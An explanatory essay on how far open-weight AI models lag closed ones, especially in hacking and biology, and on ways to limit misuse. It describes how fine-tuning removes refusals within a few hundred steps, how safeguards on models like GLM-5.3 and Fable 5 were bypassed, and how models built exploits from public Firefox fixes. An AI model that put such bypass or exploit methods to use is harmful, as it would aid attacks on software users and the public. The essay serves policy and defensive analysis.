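*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

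The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The leading open-weight model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The gap has broadly held since then, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which came out in June, in simulated attacks on computer networks.

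The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

Open-weight models also tend to refuse less. When SecureBio first ran BioTIER, no open-weight model refused even half of the dangerous prompts. At least two newer ones do better, but an attacker needs only one capable model that complies. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SecureBio concludes that even the most robust safeguards on closed models offer little practical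 security if permissive, highly capable alternatives are free to download.

Switching models can save an attacker money. AISI estimated that one long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

### What a delay of a few months is worth

In the invented outbreak example, the restriction saved 400 lives a year. If that benefit ends once an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards appears, the restriction saves 100 lives in total when the lag is three months and about 230 when it is seven. The limit still hinders legitimate users for as long as it stays in place. A company therefore has good reason to review its limits on an older model once open-weight models have caught up with it. Its newest model may still need them, because open-weight models take time to match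 each new advance.

Software makers can make good use of the time before other models catch up. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Glasswing as a head start because its members could look for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview months before GLM-5.3 offered comparable help to everyone.

But finding a flaw protects nobody until users have the fix. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use this code to build attacks on six recent Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have to load a web page. The delay therefore helps most when organisations write and install fixes quickly, and does very little for a hospital with old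 equipment that nobody can update.

A delay is probably worth less in biology, where the possible harm is greater. People can't be protected as quickly as software can be updated, because developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes years. An attacker with a long-term plan, such as a state weapons programme, can also wait a few months for the next open-weight model, though someone acting on impulse may not.

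### Why refusals don't survive a download

A model's parameters are numbers in a file, and developers train a model to refuse by adjusting some of those numbers. Anyone who has the file can adjust them further, which is called fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically puts a thin "wrapper" over them. A little more training can then restore the hidden abilities. Existing protections have consistently failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, each a small adjustment based on a batch of examples.

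Users can remove a safeguard without meaning to. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest earlier methods, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the protection quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could disable the protection without ever noticing, and the developer can't recall the copies to repair them.

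GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak even before anyone altered the model. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, so the comparison calls for some caution. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

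### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Teaching a model knowledge it never had should be harder than removing a refusal. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents related to biological threats.

The team filtered the text in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, and about 92% of documents passed. A small classifier then reviewed the rest and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist flagged. Filtering involves the same trade-off as refusals, because a strict filter also removes harmless documents that mention pathogens.

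The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that are closely related to dangerous ones. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the public version of this test, against 25% for guessing at random, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder format in which they couldn't compare the options. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

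The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words), more than ten times what the best earlier protections withstood.

This is strong evidence that filtering beats refusal training, but O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and running it for longer would have cost little. They think an attacker's main obstacle would be getting good training material. The harmless dataset and tests they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous set would need rarer expertise. These requirements might stop a lone amateur, but probably not a government.

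The models were also small, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered one got half of the biology questions right. A frontier model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology, which the experiment couldn't test. Filtering also didn't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied with the question. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a source could read it themselves. Still, a novice might need the model to explain the source or to work out why an experiment failed. No combination of defences in the study withstood every attack.

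Filtering works best for precise facts that appear in few documents. It has been much less successful against toxic language or a general willingness to help with harmful requests, because these don't depend on particular facts. It would probably do little to prevent hacking either, because finding a flaw in code draws on ordinary programming knowledge. A developer could instead withhold the training that teaches a model with good programming skills to attack systems. But Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

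A filtered model is also less useful to honest biologists. The supplier of a closed model could make up for this by giving only verified scientists a database of the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

Later results for specialised biological models are less encouraging. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences, and its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, describe a test called BioRiskEval, in which 50 steps of fine-tuning, taking less than an hour on a single chip, restored much of what the filter had removed. Even before fine-tuning, the model's internal calculations held information about the effects of mutations comparable to that in a model trained on unfiltered data.

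A likely reason is that viruses resemble one another, so a model of DNA may infer a missing virus from its relatives. A language model can't easily guess a laboratory method from unrelated articles. Evo 2 is not much of a danger yet, because its predictions of mutations' effects had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values, which Wei and colleagues consider far too low for reliable misuse. The test is therefore stronger evidence of the filter's weakness than of present risk, and a better model with the same filter would be more worrying.

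### The export controls of June 2026

Governments can also try to control who uses a closed model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government applied export controls to both. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

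The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after a suspension of almost three weeks.

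The suspension seems to have kept very little from attackers. Anthropic tested other models and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8 also spotted the flaws described in the report. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, so the order didn't affect it. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 that month. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, although the best closed American models were significantly stronger.

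Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in describing the bypass as minor. In the government's defence, officials had to act before anyone had tested the other models, and a bypass that unlocked all of Mythos 5's abilities would have been far more serious. A narrower order could have given Anthropic a few days to run those tests, or covered only the few functions in the report.

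The filter that Anthropic built in response blocks more harmless coding requests from American programmers too, although the order was about foreigners.

### Judging how serious a bypass is

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses. A company or government that treats each bypass as an emergency will repeatedly shut down useful systems. After the June episode, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale that scores a bypass on four criteria.

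| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

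According to Anthropic, the bypass in the Amazon report would score low on capability gain and breadth. The company promises to start work on countermeasures for the most severe class, such as a bypass that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, as soon as it confirms the severity.

The June proposal didn't explain how to combine the scores. Adding them would be a mistake, because a well-known, easy bypass would score high on two criteria even if it did no harm because it gave users nothing they couldn't get from a free model. Multiplying them would better estimate the harm avoided, since a zero for uplift would make the product zero.

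Scores also go out of date. Discoverability can go from low to high in an afternoon if someone posts the method online, while capability gain falls as open-weight models improve. The company that has to fix a bypass shouldn't be the only one to score it, because a low score saves it work and embarrassment.

### Whom each enforcement tool reaches

| Tool | Whom it reaches | Who escapes it | Main cost |
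|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company's own users | Users of other models | Harmless requests blocked, customers lost |
| Audits | Developers that accept auditors or have to | Foreign developers, people who alter a downloaded model | Staff time, exposure of trade secrets |
| Liability | Companies whose assets a court can seize | Anonymous publishers, most foreign ones | Claims come after the harm; cautious developers may stop publishing |
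| Export control | Suppliers under the government's jurisdiction and their foreign users | Foreign developers, anyone who already has a copy | Honest foreign users lose access |
| Rules for hosts | People who rent a model or the computers to run it | People with their own hardware, hosts in other countries | Less privacy for customers |
| Screening of DNA orders | Anyone who buys DNA from a supplier that screens | Customers of suppliers that don't | Checks and delays for laboratories |

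An open-weight developer's policy matters mostly before release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it then published them under a licence that lets anyone use and change the model. Two weeks may be enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but it is short compared with the months that Anthropic's partners had.

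Audits are also most useful before release, when the developer can still act on the result. Data filtering is an obvious thing to audit. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several frontier developers said they filtered their training data, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. An auditor could check both without publishing the list of removed material.

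Liability gives developers a financial reason to be careful even where no regulator has written a rule. The EU's ban on AI-made intimate pictures suggests a possible test based on whether the harm was foreseeable and the provider had reasonable safeguards. That test is awkward to apply to open-weight models because it is well known that users can remove refusals, so a court could call almost any misuse foreseeable. If developers stopped publishing weights for that reason, hospitals that run models privately and researchers who study how models work would lose a valuable resource. A fairer rule might hold developers liable only if they skipped precautions that last after release, such as filtering training data.

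Rules for hosts are promising because the best open-weight models are too big for most people's computers. GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters take up 320 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, about ten times what a top gaming graphics card has. Most users therefore rent the model, or the machines to run it, from a company that could apply a classifier and check accounts. A host that runs the model for its customers can do this fairly easily. A host that rents out bare machines usually can't see what its customers run, and forcing it to look would expose a great deal of private work.

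The effect of host rules would also fade. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. Host rules could therefore extend the delay from perhaps six months to a year, at least in the countries that adopt them.

Some people think governments should stop trying to restrict models. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on securing their own and companies' computer systems. This is at least half right for hacking, since open-weight models already do much of what the limits on closed ones are meant to prevent. But improving security takes time, and the limits give defenders some of that time. The argument is weaker for biology, where defences take much longer to build.

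Biology does have one good control outside the model, the screening of DNA orders. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually needs to buy DNA, and many of the companies that make it already compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The check is the same whether the buyer got help from Fable 5, from GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed or from a textbook. A buyer can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen. A legal duty to screen would close that gap within a country, and customs officers can stop a parcel of DNA at the border, though they can't stop a model from being downloaded.
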